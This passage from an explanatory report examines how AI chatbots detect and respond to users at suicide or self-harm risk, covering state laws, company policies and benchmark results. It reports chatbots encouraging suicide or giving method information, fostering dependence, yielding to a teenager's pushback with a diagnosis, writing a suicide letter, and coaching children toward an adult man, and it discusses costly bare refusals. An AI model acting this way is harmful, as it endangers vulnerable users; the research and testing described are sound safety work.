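| Model | Right crisis, right turn | Right crisis, anywhere in the conversation | Explicit disclosures only |
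|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 70 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 69 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49 | 67 | 73 |
| Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model | 44 | 63 | 71 |
| The same model after special training | 51 | 69 | 76 |

These scores would be higher if the models only had to detect danger, because a model that recognized the danger but named the wrong crisis earned no credit. The general models also date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Still, the drop from the second column to the first matters for a live chatbot, which has to act at a particular moment. In the last row, training on suitable dialogues brought a fairly small model close to the best large ones. That is encouraging for operators, who need a model cheap enough to run on every conversation.

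The mistakes were often understandable. When a user wrote "I'm officially 100 days clean today," the clinicians marked a past crisis, but all six models compared flagged nothing. When another user described an abusive former partner in the past tense, all six treated the abuse as over, though the clinicians judged it to be continuing. Other models raised false alarms. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest recall for individual turns, but it wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the turns in which the clinicians saw no crisis.

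The clinicians agreed only moderately at first, and an additional expert helped resolve the disputed turns. Many conversations also lacked early warnings. Only about half of the 417 with an explicit disclosure also contained an Alert, so even a perfect classifier would often have had nothing to detect before the disclosure. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) similarly found that models recognized suicide attempts in Chinese group chats poorly until they had processed most of the conversation.

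Models can also become worse at detecting suicidal ideation as conversations get longer. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, into psychotherapy transcripts and synthetic conversations at points up to 200 turns in. Then 49 models and eight clinicians classified the statements. The clinicians averaged an F1 of 86 out of 100 both at the start and after 200 turns. In every model family, scores fell when the statements appeared later in the conversation, though larger and newer models did better.

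Despite the decline, eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed the clinicians at 200 turns. Operators that use small models to save money have more reason to worry. So do operators that rely on the chatbot alone, because the models in the study had only one task, whereas a chatbot may have to notice a warning sign while explaining algebra.

Kalinich and colleagues also found that the content of the earlier conversation affected performance more than its length, and that adversarial conversations reduced it most. Repeating the instructions partly helped. The top models typically recovered 89% of the lost performance in therapy transcripts but only 38% in adversarial ones. An operator can build this remedy into a separate classifier by sending it fresh instructions with every check. Consistent with this, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found no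 significant decline in a layered detection system, but the longest conversations it tested had only 18 turns.

### Why most alerts may be wrong

False alarms can inflate estimates of how many users are at risk, and they also make individual alerts unreliable. Suppose 1,500 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15%. A classifier that catches 90% of them finds 1,350. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it raises 9,985 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alerts are right. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

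The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. All the error rates are invented for illustration.

| Case | People found | People missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Better classifier: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,350 | 150 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| Higher threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |
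| First classifier, but 3.5% of users at risk | 31,500 | 3,500 | 9,650 | 77% |

An operator has to improve the classifier to cut false alarms tenfold without missing more people at risk. Raising the threshold doesn't require that work, but it misses more people, as the third row shows. The last row uses roughly the share of Ash sessions with known suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The same software's flags are far more likely to be correct on a mental health app than on a general-purpose assistant, so a vendor's precision figure for one product is a poor guide to its precision on another.

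Whether 12% is good enough depends on the action. It is probably good enough for showing a banner, since about seven people would see it unnecessarily for each person who needs it. Human review would require far more staff. At the first row's rates, a service with 1.2 billion users would generate about 13.6 million alerts. If each took five minutes to review and the alerts recurred weekly, the operator would need more than 28,000 full-time reviewers.

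Operators can reduce this load with a second automated check. If that check kept 90% of the correct alerts in the first row and dismissed 90% of the false ones, about 55% of the remaining alerts would be correct, but the number of people missed would rise from 150 to 285. These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because the same ambiguous sentence can confuse both.

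### What the law leaves to the operator

Statutes specify what triggers an operator's duty but rarely how reliably the operator must recognize it. California's SB 243 requires a crisis referral if a user "expresses" suicidal ideation or self-harm. The June 2026 draft of SB 1119, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, required the referral if the operator "determines" that a child has done so. The draft also required operators to warn children with linked accounts that, if the chatbot "detects" signs of risk, a parent might be told.

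If a duty begins when the user "expresses" something, it applies whether or not the software notices, so an operator that misses a clear statement may have broken the law. A high threshold may keep the duty from ever arising if it begins only when the operator "determines" something. Two companies could install the same classifier, one with the settings in the first row of the table and the other with those in the third. Both could say that they refer every child they determine to be at risk, while one misses 150 people and the other 600. "Expresses" avoids the incentive to set a high threshold, but a court would have to decide whether a user who says they are 100 days clean is expressing self-harm.

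SB 243 comes closer to setting a standard. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a paper on measuring suicide risk, notes that the law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." This would presumably rule out an untested list of keywords, but it sets no limit on how many people a method may miss. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three leading models checked the same 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The models agreed on more than nine items in ten, and an operator could reasonably defend using any of them, yet Claude flagged about 50% more items than GPT-5. Anthropic's protocol has a section on evidence-based methods but states no threshold or error rate.

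California's annual reports on crisis referrals won't show how accurately an operator identifies users at risk. In the first two rows of the table, both operators find the same 1,350 people, but the one with the worse classifier would report nearly five times as many referrals and might look more diligent as a result.

Legislators could set a minimum share of at-risk users that classifiers must catch, but a threshold suitable for showing a banner would not be suitable for calling a parent, and any number would soon be out of date. A more workable rule would require operators to run their classifiers on a common set of conversations labeled by clinicians, then publish the share of cases caught and the share of false alarms. The work of Byun and colleagues suggests that building such a set is possible. Examiners would have to keep the set secret so that companies couldn't train on it, and resolve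 the cases on which clinicians disagree.

### What scanning costs users

A classifier has to process the messages of a million people to find 1,500 who may be at risk. Most of the others will never know that software has scored them for suicide risk. The scoring itself may do them little harm, but the records could, because a flag is a guess about someone's mental health that a hacker or a court order could expose even if it is wrong. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time, but doesn't say how long. Evaluators rated the summaries' factual accuracy at 4.34 out of 5, which is a good average, but some summaries could still be wrong about someone's suicidal thoughts.

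Privacy rules can also make it harder to detect risk. Under the June draft of SB 1119, children's conversations would have been deleted within 48 hours by default. This would have protected children from leaks and profiling, but a despairing message sent on Monday would have been gone by Thursday, when it might have changed how the chatbot interpreted a new question. An exception for brief safety notes would help, but it would mean keeping the most sensitive part of the record.

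Human review is more intrusive. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that reviewers have limited access to user information and work within secure systems under confidentiality requirements. But at a precision of 12%, most of the people whose conversations they read would not be at risk. Operators can at least avoid sharing conversations with another company by running a model locally. *aipsy-judge* reports that a local model built for the study caught 92% of the crises in its tests.

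False alarms also have drawbacks. A novelist can ignore one banner, but someone who sees one every evening will learn to ignore them all, including on a night when they need help. Reviewers face the same problem, which clinicians call alert fatigue. A person describing their recovery may feel that the chatbot has treated them as an emergency, and a grieving person may get a more guarded answer than they wanted.

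The most serious drawback would be that users disclose less. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear a provider will call their parents if they mention self-harm. If they come to expect the same of chatbots, some will use vaguer words or stop mentioning it, and detection will get worse for the people who need it most. Sophie Rottenberg, whose death NPR reported, told ChatGPT what she had kept from her therapist. Nobody knows whether she would have told it if she had expected a person to read her messages.

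## What the chatbot should say to someone at risk

After software flags a message, the chatbot has to answer it within seconds, usually without knowing who wrote it. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that the answer must not help the person die and that it should mention a crisis line. They disagree about whether the chatbot should keep talking about suicide.

### Four replies to one message

Suppose an adult tells a chatbot, "I can't keep doing this. I don't see a way out." This person may be planning suicide or may have had a terrible week at work. Companies and lawmakers have proposed roughly four ways to answer, and the table gives an invented example of each.

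| Policy | What the person would read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I'm not able to discuss this topic." | Offers no help and no route to it |
| Refer and stop | A sentence of sympathy and the 988 number, then nothing more on the subject | Ends the exchange before anyone knows how serious it is |
| Ask and stay | "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?", then a question about whether the person is safe right now | The chatbot can do little with the answer |
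| Support and guide | A few sentences that take the distress seriously, then help with choosing someone to call and what to tell them | May keep a person chatting who needs help at once |

Only a direct question is likely to reveal whether the person is in danger or hates their job. Under the two policies that stop early, both people would get the same answer. A chatbot can also both ask and guide, as crisis counselors learn to do.

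### What research on human helpers supports

Studies have not found that asking someone directly about suicide puts the idea into their head, though many people worry that it could. In 2005 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported a trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Some students filled in a questionnaire that asked about suicide, and others filled in one that didn't. Two days later, those who had answered the suicide questions were no more distressed or suicidal than the rest. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after such questions.

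The students answered on paper, so the result doesn't depend on a warm or skilled interviewer and may well hold when a chatbot asks the questions. But the researchers also arranged help for students whose answers suggested they were in danger, whereas a chatbot can often do little more than continue the conversation when someone answers "yes".

Crisis lines appear to help the people who call them. In a 2007 study, Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centers and found that their intent to die fell during the call. The study had no comparison group, and people in crisis often improve with time. A 2013 trial provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomized when each of 17 centers trained its counselors in a standard method of suicide intervention. Callers who reached a counselor with this training were less depressed and less suicidal by the end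 of the call than those who reached one without it. So what the helper says seems to matter, as well as having somebody answer.

Few people use a helpline when a website shows them the number without any context, as Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be the least willing to seek help, a pattern called help negation, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026). A policy of referring users to a helpline and then stopping may therefore work worst for those in the greatest danger.

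A bare refusal could itself do harm. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, often because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening someone. A person who already feels like a burden could easily take "I'm not able to discuss this" as one more rejection.

There is less direct evidence on refusals. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. The two groups combined rated the immediate effects worse than the lasting ones. Most of the examples came from news stories and online complaints, which may have lowered the scores.

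Suicide prevention groups have also written safe-messaging guidance, mainly for journalists. It advises against describing methods, presenting suicide as a solution or blaming it on a single cause, and it encourages stories of people who got through a crisis. Studies of news coverage support this advice. In a 2020 analysis, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% after reports of a celebrity's suicide, and that when the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%.

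The rule against describing suicide methods in news reports applies easily to chatbots. The advice to keep coverage brief applies less well, because most newspaper readers weren't thinking about suicide until they saw the headline, whereas the person typing to the chatbot already is.

Human helpers have other advantages over software. A counselor can hear that a caller is drunk, or stay on the line while a colleague calls an ambulance. Callers may also take some comfort in knowing that a stranger has chosen to stay. Nepal and colleagues write that nobody has tested which kinds of continued conversation with a chatbot best lead people to seek help.

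### When the person turns the referral down

People in crisis often decline a referral, and most chatbot laws do not address what should happen next. Oregon's law comes closest because it has a rule on further intervention. Nepal and colleagues studied this situation in September 2026, using 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

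All the chatbots began in nearly the same way. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, almost always in the first reply, and 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. Their later replies differed greatly. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 of the user's ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so through an average of 0.01. But Gemini hardly ever asked about safety once the subject had changed, while the four Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply during the refusals.

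In one conversation, the user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it. Claude's reply began, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Claude also checked whether the user was safe, but it no longer mentioned anyone else who could help. This reply is kinder than repeatedly giving a phone number, and it is probably what a lonely person hopes to read, but Claude also accepts the role of the person's main supporter by sending it. The chatbots that stopped referring users to other help soonest were generally the ones that most often presented themselves as the user's source of support.

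Gatekeeper training prepares teachers, coaches and other laypeople to help someone who is suicidal. Trainees learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. If the person refused, a gatekeeper would try to find out why. The person might be worried about the cost, or afraid that a counselor would send the police. Only 2% of the chatbot replies that urged outside help asked about such obstacles. Having chatbots ask about them looks like the most promising change available, because a chatbot could then take the refusal seriously and still encourage the person to accept human help.

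Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the system prompts and banners that a consumer app may add. A Claude.ai user might still have seen a helpline banner after the chatbot stopped mentioning a helpline.

### What the companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who can override them. The October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since updated, puts the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at the highest level, so neither a user nor a company building on the model can switch it off. The rule also covers indirect statements and requires the model to let the user know they aren't alone and to advise immediate help if danger is imminent.

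OpenAI ranks its guidance on tone lower, so developers can override it. By default, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid judgment, empty reassurance and diagnosis, and "never change or quit the conversation". A company that builds a homework tutor on an OpenAI model could apparently tell it to return to algebra after giving a crisis line, but the company could not tell it to help with self-harm.

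The document includes sample replies to a user who says they might kill themselves. The approved reply expresses sympathy, suggests talking to someone the user trusts and lists two crisis services. OpenAI rejects a curt referral that opens with a statement that the chatbot is not a therapist, a cheerful reminder of all there is to live for, and a change of subject. But the approved reply includes no question about whether the user has a plan or is safe right now, which is surprising given the research on asking. OpenAI's models may do more than the sample. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, 91% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna after the subject had changed included a question about safety.

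OpenAI added Under-18 Principles for teenagers in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits OpenAI to putting teen safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships, treating teenagers as neither children nor adults, and being transparent. The models should take extra care with self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior. If danger is imminent, they should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line. CDO Magazine reports that the rules also bar advice that would help a teenager hide unsafe behavior from parents.

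Anthropic's published protocol is closest to the policy of support and guidance. The company trains Claude to stay supportive and encourage users to contact professionals and people they trust, and it states that Claude is not a substitute for clinical care. It justifies this approach with crisis intervention research, which emphasizes reducing isolation, helping people manage their emotions and making sure they feel heard. The Claude models' low persistence in the tests seems inconsistent with encouraging human contact.

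Anthropic also tells users what to expect from a helpline, which may help someone who is afraid to call more than a phone number alone. It offers a free safety plan, normally a short written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Safety plans have shown good results in emergency departments, but staff there usually help write the plan and often phone the patient afterwards.

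Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes something closer to referring and stopping. It asks Congress to require "pause-and-direct" protocols. When a user raises a concerning topic related to self-harm, the chatbot would pause the query and show crisis resource pages, in coordination with lifeline services. Google does not say whether the conversation would then resume. If it did, the pause would work much like a banner that the user cannot miss. If it did not, the chatbot would end the conversation for a nurse asking about warning signs as well as for a teenager asking for help.

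The best argument for pausing is that clinicians can approve every word of a fixed page in advance. An auditor could also check in a few minutes whether the page appears. Meta made a similar choice for minors in 2025, when it said its chatbots would refer them to experts instead of discussing self-harm directly, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. This policy protects against the kind of answer that the Raine family describes in its lawsuit. But it leaves people who won't call for help with nobody to talk to, and companies will rarely hear about those cases.

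### What SB 243 asks operators to prevent

California's SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The phrase could cover only content that encourages or assists suicide, or it could cover anything on the subject, including the question "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" and a conversation about how someone got through the previous night.

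The narrow reading is more plausible. The same sentence treats a referral to a crisis service as one way of preventing such content, so the legislature clearly expected the chatbot to respond when the subject came up. The law also requires evidence-based methods, which supports the narrow reading because clinicians usually measure suicidal ideation by asking direct questions.

A company's lawyers might still act on the broad reading without believing it, though. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that people injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A chatbot that asks about suicide and then mishandles the answer leaves a longer and more painful transcript for a jury than one that shows a phone number and changes the subject. The law may therefore discourage helpful conversation even if no judge adopts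 the broad reading. An operator can reduce the risk by explaining in its published protocol why its chatbot asks questions, since the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to guarantee every sentence the chatbot produces.

The June 2026 draft of SB 1119 was clearer. It targeted statements that "promote" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and it called for timely support within the service as well as a referral, which suggests that giving a phone number alone would not have been enough. But it also barred chatbots, with some exceptions, from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's mental health. A cautious company might worry that asking a series of questions about suicidal intent counts as diagnosis. Legislators could remove most of this doubt by stating that asking about safety, listening and giving prevention information are not prohibited.

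### What adults can claim and what changes for minors

Defenders of adult autonomy argue that a chatbot should respect the freedom adults already have to refuse life-saving treatment, read almost anything in a library and think about death without anyone's permission. Many people live with suicidal thoughts for years, and talking about those thoughts can help them avoid acting on them. If a chatbot treats every dark remark as an emergency, such people will say less. Samaritans, the British helpline, has long held that callers should make their own decisions wherever possible. The strongest form of this argument is that a chatbot should talk honestly, give accurate information and accept it when someone declines a hotline, without pretending the danger has gone.

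The case for protecting adults is that suicidal crises often narrow a person's thinking and then pass. About nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A chatbot that refuses to help someone die is therefore probably doing what that person will want in a month. It also can't reliably judge whether an adult is thinking clearly. If it is too cautious with someone who is, that person loses some time and patience, but if it is not cautious enough with someone who isn't, that person may die.

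These positions conflict less than they seem to, because defenders of autonomy mostly want chatbots to talk openly, while protectors mostly fear that chatbots will give practical help. A chatbot can talk frankly with an adult about wanting to die while declining to explain how to do it. The positions do conflict when an adult wants that explanation, but the case for refusing is much stronger there. OpenAI lists users' freedom among its general principles, but its self-harm rule cannot be overridden for adults or teenagers.

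The law already gives less weight to minors' own choices, and adolescents act on impulse more often than adults do. Both support stricter limits on what a chatbot tells them. Common Sense Media goes further and advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental health or emotional support at all. It argues that a multi-use assistant can't reliably tell when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone to other help. This describes the difficulty fairly, and it applies to ChatGPT and Gemini too.

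A chatbot need not say less to a teenager who is already in distress. California lets children as young as 12 consent to outpatient counseling in many cases, because some would never ask for help if a parent had to approve it. A teenager who tells a chatbot before telling anyone else may be in the same position. The chatbot can decline to help hide dangerous behavior, as OpenAI's rules require, and still listen, ask about safety and help the teenager choose an adult to tell.

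### Requests that divide people

Factual questions about suicide are the most common disputed requests and mostly the easiest. A chatbot should be able to explain warning signs, describe what happens when someone calls 988, or help a parent plan a difficult conversation. The dispute is about facts that could also help someone die. Those who favor answering point out that students, nurses and novelists ask such questions too, that the facts are available elsewhere, and that a refusal may send a person at risk to a forum where strangers encourage suicide. Those who favor refusing cite research showing that making a common method harder to obtain often reduces suicides overall, because many people do not switch to another. Delay matters in a short crisis, so the availability of information elsewhere is a weak reason to supply it instantly.

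The right answer to an innocent question can depend on what the user has already said. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions losing a job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary household item. OpenAI approves a reply that expresses concern and suggests getting help, and rejects one that names a shop. A rule like this will sometimes offend a person who only wanted the item. That seems acceptable, though less so if the chatbot keeps refusing after the user gives a plausible explanation.

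Chatbots should allow more fiction and song lyrics about suicide than a cautious company might. A filter that blocked every lyric about suicide would block songs that may help prevent it, such as one the rapper Logic released in 2017 about a man who wants to die and finds a reason to live. Its title was the American crisis line's phone number. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated that over 34 days of intense public attention to the song, the line received about 9,900 more calls than expected and the country had about 245 fewer suicides. The estimate for suicides is quite uncertain.

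A person at risk can present a real question as research for a story. A chatbot can handle many of these requests by writing about a character's despair and its effect on others without technical detail, which few stories need. But it should treat a request for a farewell letter in the user's own name as a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, not as fiction. Fortune (2026) describes a watchdog group's test from the previous year in which ChatGPT would write a suicide letter to a 13-year-old's parents if asked.

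People who already injure themselves sometimes ask how to do so less dangerously. Clinicians call giving such advice harm reduction, and they disagree about it. Supporters argue that some patients can't stop immediately, that demanding they stop drives them away, and that a less serious injury is better than a worse one. In 2011 Britain's guideline body, NICE, told clinicians they could consider such strategies when stopping was unrealistic in the short term. Opponents worry that the advice makes self-harm seem normal and that any technique can go wrong.

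For a chatbot, the opponents have the better case, at least on techniques. NICE was advising clinicians who knew the patient and could see the injury, and a chatbot has neither advantage. OpenAI's rules against enabling self-harm and normalizing harmful behavior also support the opponents. But refusing to give first aid advice protects nobody, because someone who is already hurt needs to know how to care for a wound and when to go to a hospital.

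Eating disorders are harder to cover with a rule because the dangerous information is often ordinary. A calorie target that suits one adult can worsen another's eating disorder. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it had given them weight-loss advice. Common Sense Media (2025) found that leading chatbots had become considerably better at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content but remained unsafe for the wider range of conditions that affect young people, including eating disorders.

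In OpenAI's sample exchange, a user expresses disgust at their body and asks how to starve without anyone noticing. The approved reply is sympathetic and declines, but it then offers "alternative ways to get to what you want" and refers the user to nobody. That offer is a mistake because what the user wants may be a symptom of an eating disorder. A better reply would ask how much they have been eating and suggest seeing a doctor. The chatbot has another reason not to help teenagers hide how little they eat, since a leading treatment for adolescent anorexia puts parents in charge of meals. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists eating disorders among the areas where stronger protections apply by default.

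Lawful assisted dying is the clearest case for treating adults differently. California allows a doctor to prescribe life-ending medication to an adult who is expected to die within six months and is capable of making the decision. Several other states have similar laws. Under the California statute, such a death is not suicide, so SB 243 presumably doesn't restrict information about assisted dying. If a woman with terminal cancer asks whether she qualifies under the law, a crisis number alone is a useless answer.

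Opponents reply that a depressed person can borrow the language of assisted dying, and that a chatbot can't verify a diagnosis. Many disability advocates add that people who depend on others may already feel pressure to die. A chatbot can respect both concerns by explaining the law, palliative care and how to raise the subject with a doctor, while leaving questions about the medication to the doctors who must approve the request. This works less well in countries such as the Netherlands, where some people qualify because of psychiatric suffering, so the same sentence may express both a lawful request and a treatable crisis. No American state extends these laws to minors. A chatbot can still explain them to a 15-year-old for a school debate, but if a 15-year-old asks how to qualify, it should ask how they are doing.

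## How well the protections work in tests

Chatbot companies publish rules for how their products should treat a teenager in danger, and outside researchers now test whether the products follow them. Researchers can't ethically ask suicidal children to test a chatbot, so they usually simulate the child with software. They have found large differences between chatbots, and some failures persist even after a chatbot is told the user's age.

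### How a multi-turn test works

Early tests mostly asked single questions. In 2025, McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each, and compared the replies with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. ChatGPT and Claude did not directly answer the riskiest questions, but the chatbots were inconsistent on medium-risk questions. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can't show what a chatbot does when a teenager first reveals the danger in the eighth message or argues with its advice.

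A multi-turn test scores a whole conversation and has four parts:

- A scenario describes a person, their situation, and what they will reveal or hold back.
- A simulated user, which is a language model playing that person, talks to the chatbot.
- A rubric lists what a safe chatbot would and wouldn't do.
- A judge, usually another language model, checks the transcript against the rubric.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind for suicide risk. The team worked with clinicians to create 100 personas: 30 each at high, medium and low risk, and ten at no risk to check for false alarms. They recommend two conversations per persona, each up to 30 turns long. The judge then works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious failures in each area. When it finds a failure, it records the rating and moves to the next area,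 so a developer can see what lowered the score. Testing one company's model costs about $220, so a developer could afford to run the test before every release.

### What SAFE-Teen found

In November 2026, Mock and colleagues, from Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI, published SAFE-Teen, one of the most detailed tests so far of chatbot safety for teenagers. Clinicians wrote its 106 scenarios, which cover suicide, self-harm, abuse, eating disorders, drugs, medical advice and attachment to the chatbot. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions and ran them on 18 chatbots, which produced 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges. A judge scored each conversation on whichever of 22 criteria applied.

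The versions differ in how the teenager behaves. A conversation runs until the chatbot offers help, sets a limit or asks about something the teenager has held back. The software then copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as agreeing to tell a parent or refusing. Because the earlier messages are identical, the researchers can see how much the reply changes the chatbot's behavior.

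The researchers ran every scenario with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and included safety instructions based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without the prompt and 24.9% with it.

These percentages are higher than the failure rate in a typical conversation because a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of about nine versions. If it failed independently in 6% of conversations, it would fail at least once in nine about 43% of the time. The versions share their opening messages, so they aren't independent, but the rates for single versions were lower. Without the prompt, chatbots failed about 20% of criteria when the teenager accepted help and 24% when the teenager declined it.

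The table shows seven of the 18 chatbots, with failure rates calculated from the researchers' counts. "Urgent dangers" covers suicide, self-harm, abuse, violence, psychosis, eating disorders and drugs.

| Model | No added prompt | Teen prompt | Teen prompt, urgent dangers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning | 28.9% | 7.5% | 11.3% |
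| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.5% | 13.9% | 10.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal reasoning | 40.1% | 14.5% | 19.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43.4% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4% | 31.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 43.6% | 48.5% |

Across all 18, the rates ran from 14.0% to 62.4% without the prompt and from 7.5% to 43.6% with it. GPT-6.1 Sol did best without the prompt, the condition that matters most for teenagers whom an operator has mistaken for adults. Meta's Muse Spark did best with the prompt, but only when it had plenty of time to reason. With minimal reasoning, it failed about twice as often, so a free version that limits reasoning to save money could be less safe than the paid one.

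The prompt worked much better on some dangers than on others. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. But even with the prompt, the judge rated 67% of results on emotional dependence as only partly meeting the criterion, which leaves about 18% that met it fully. Failures to recognize indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed near 75%.

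A likely reason is that the prompt included explicit instructions to avoid dependence and romance. It also included an instruction to send a teenager in immediate danger to emergency help, but that doesn't help if the chatbot fails to detect the danger. Scoring may also explain part of the difference, because the criteria on indirect risk and recent self-harm are pass-or-fail. A chatbot that asks about an injury but not about suicidal intent gets no partial credit.

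Suppose an operator uses such a prompt but mistakes 12% of teenagers for adults, the share reported for ChatGPT in early 2026. On SAFE-Teen's averages, the overall failure rate would be about 27%. Identifying every teenager would lower it only to 24.9%, and most of the remaining failures would involve teenagers the operator had already recognized.

Chatbots also failed more often when a teenager pushed back. Without the prompt, pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on diagnosing mental illness and 9.7 on advice about medication. The prompt cut the increase to 4.0 points for substance misuse but only to 9.9 for diagnosing mental illness. In one conversation without the prompt, a 16-year-old with nightmares about a relative who used to hit them asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this was PTSD. Claude first answered that nobody could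 diagnose that from a chat. The teenager kept asking and complained of being sent away, and Claude eventually replied that PTSD was likely, though it had learned little more about the symptoms.

Declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the prompt, but by only 1.6 points with it. So a short instruction seems to stop a chatbot from becoming the teenager's main support, at least within 20 exchanges.

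Nine of the chatbots saved their reasoning before replying, and this may provide the most useful result for developers. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not plan every step the criterion required, 58% failed. When it did both, only 14% failed. Some of that difference may be because the cases with complete plans were easier, and the results rely on another AI model's labels of the reasoning. Still, teaching a model to recognize risk seems to achieve little unless it also learns how to respond.

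In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified a risk but then skipped or delayed a required step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. For example, Grok 4.7's reasoning identified that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm but ruled out asking about it. Respecting the refusal left the chatbot without the information needed to judge how serious the danger was.

### Companion apps and younger children

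SAFE-Teen tested models rather than the apps children use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products through their public interfaces, with whatever safeguards the companies had added. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. They created six simulated users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, at two stages of a crisis: suicidal thoughts without a plan, and explicit planning. Each of the 960 conversations lasted 20 turns. A judge counted nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as validating harmful beliefs, shaming the user or taking the place of professional care.

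At least five harmful behaviors appeared in 85% to 93% of conversations with the three Character.AI personas and in 77% of those with Replika, both companion apps. Among general-purpose assistants, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The companion apps generally had higher rates than the assistants, but a law that covered only companion apps would have missed Grok.

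The gap widened when the user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. In 71% of the planning conversations with companion apps, the app glorified or normalized suicide, encouraged a step toward it or gave information about methods. Grok fully recognized the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still produced repeated harm in most of them. This fits Mock and colleagues' finding that noticing a risk is not enough.

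The researchers tested only three of the tens of millions of characters that Character.AI's users have made. These can't represent the rest, especially since the researchers chose one, "Bully Cheerleader", for its hostility. But "Best Friend", which they chose as a benign companion, did almost as badly. Character.AI also bars minors from open-ended chat, so the results for the teenage personas mainly apply to children who get past its age check.

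KORA is a child-safety benchmark that covers 26 risks, from grooming to cheating on homework. Its *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 apps with simulated users aged 10 to 12 and 13 to 17. The benchmark's judge failed 47% of the 1,144 conversations, and no app earned the top grade. Seven apps coached a simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia a helpline number that had been disconnected since 2023. A test that only checked for a referral might have counted that response as a success.

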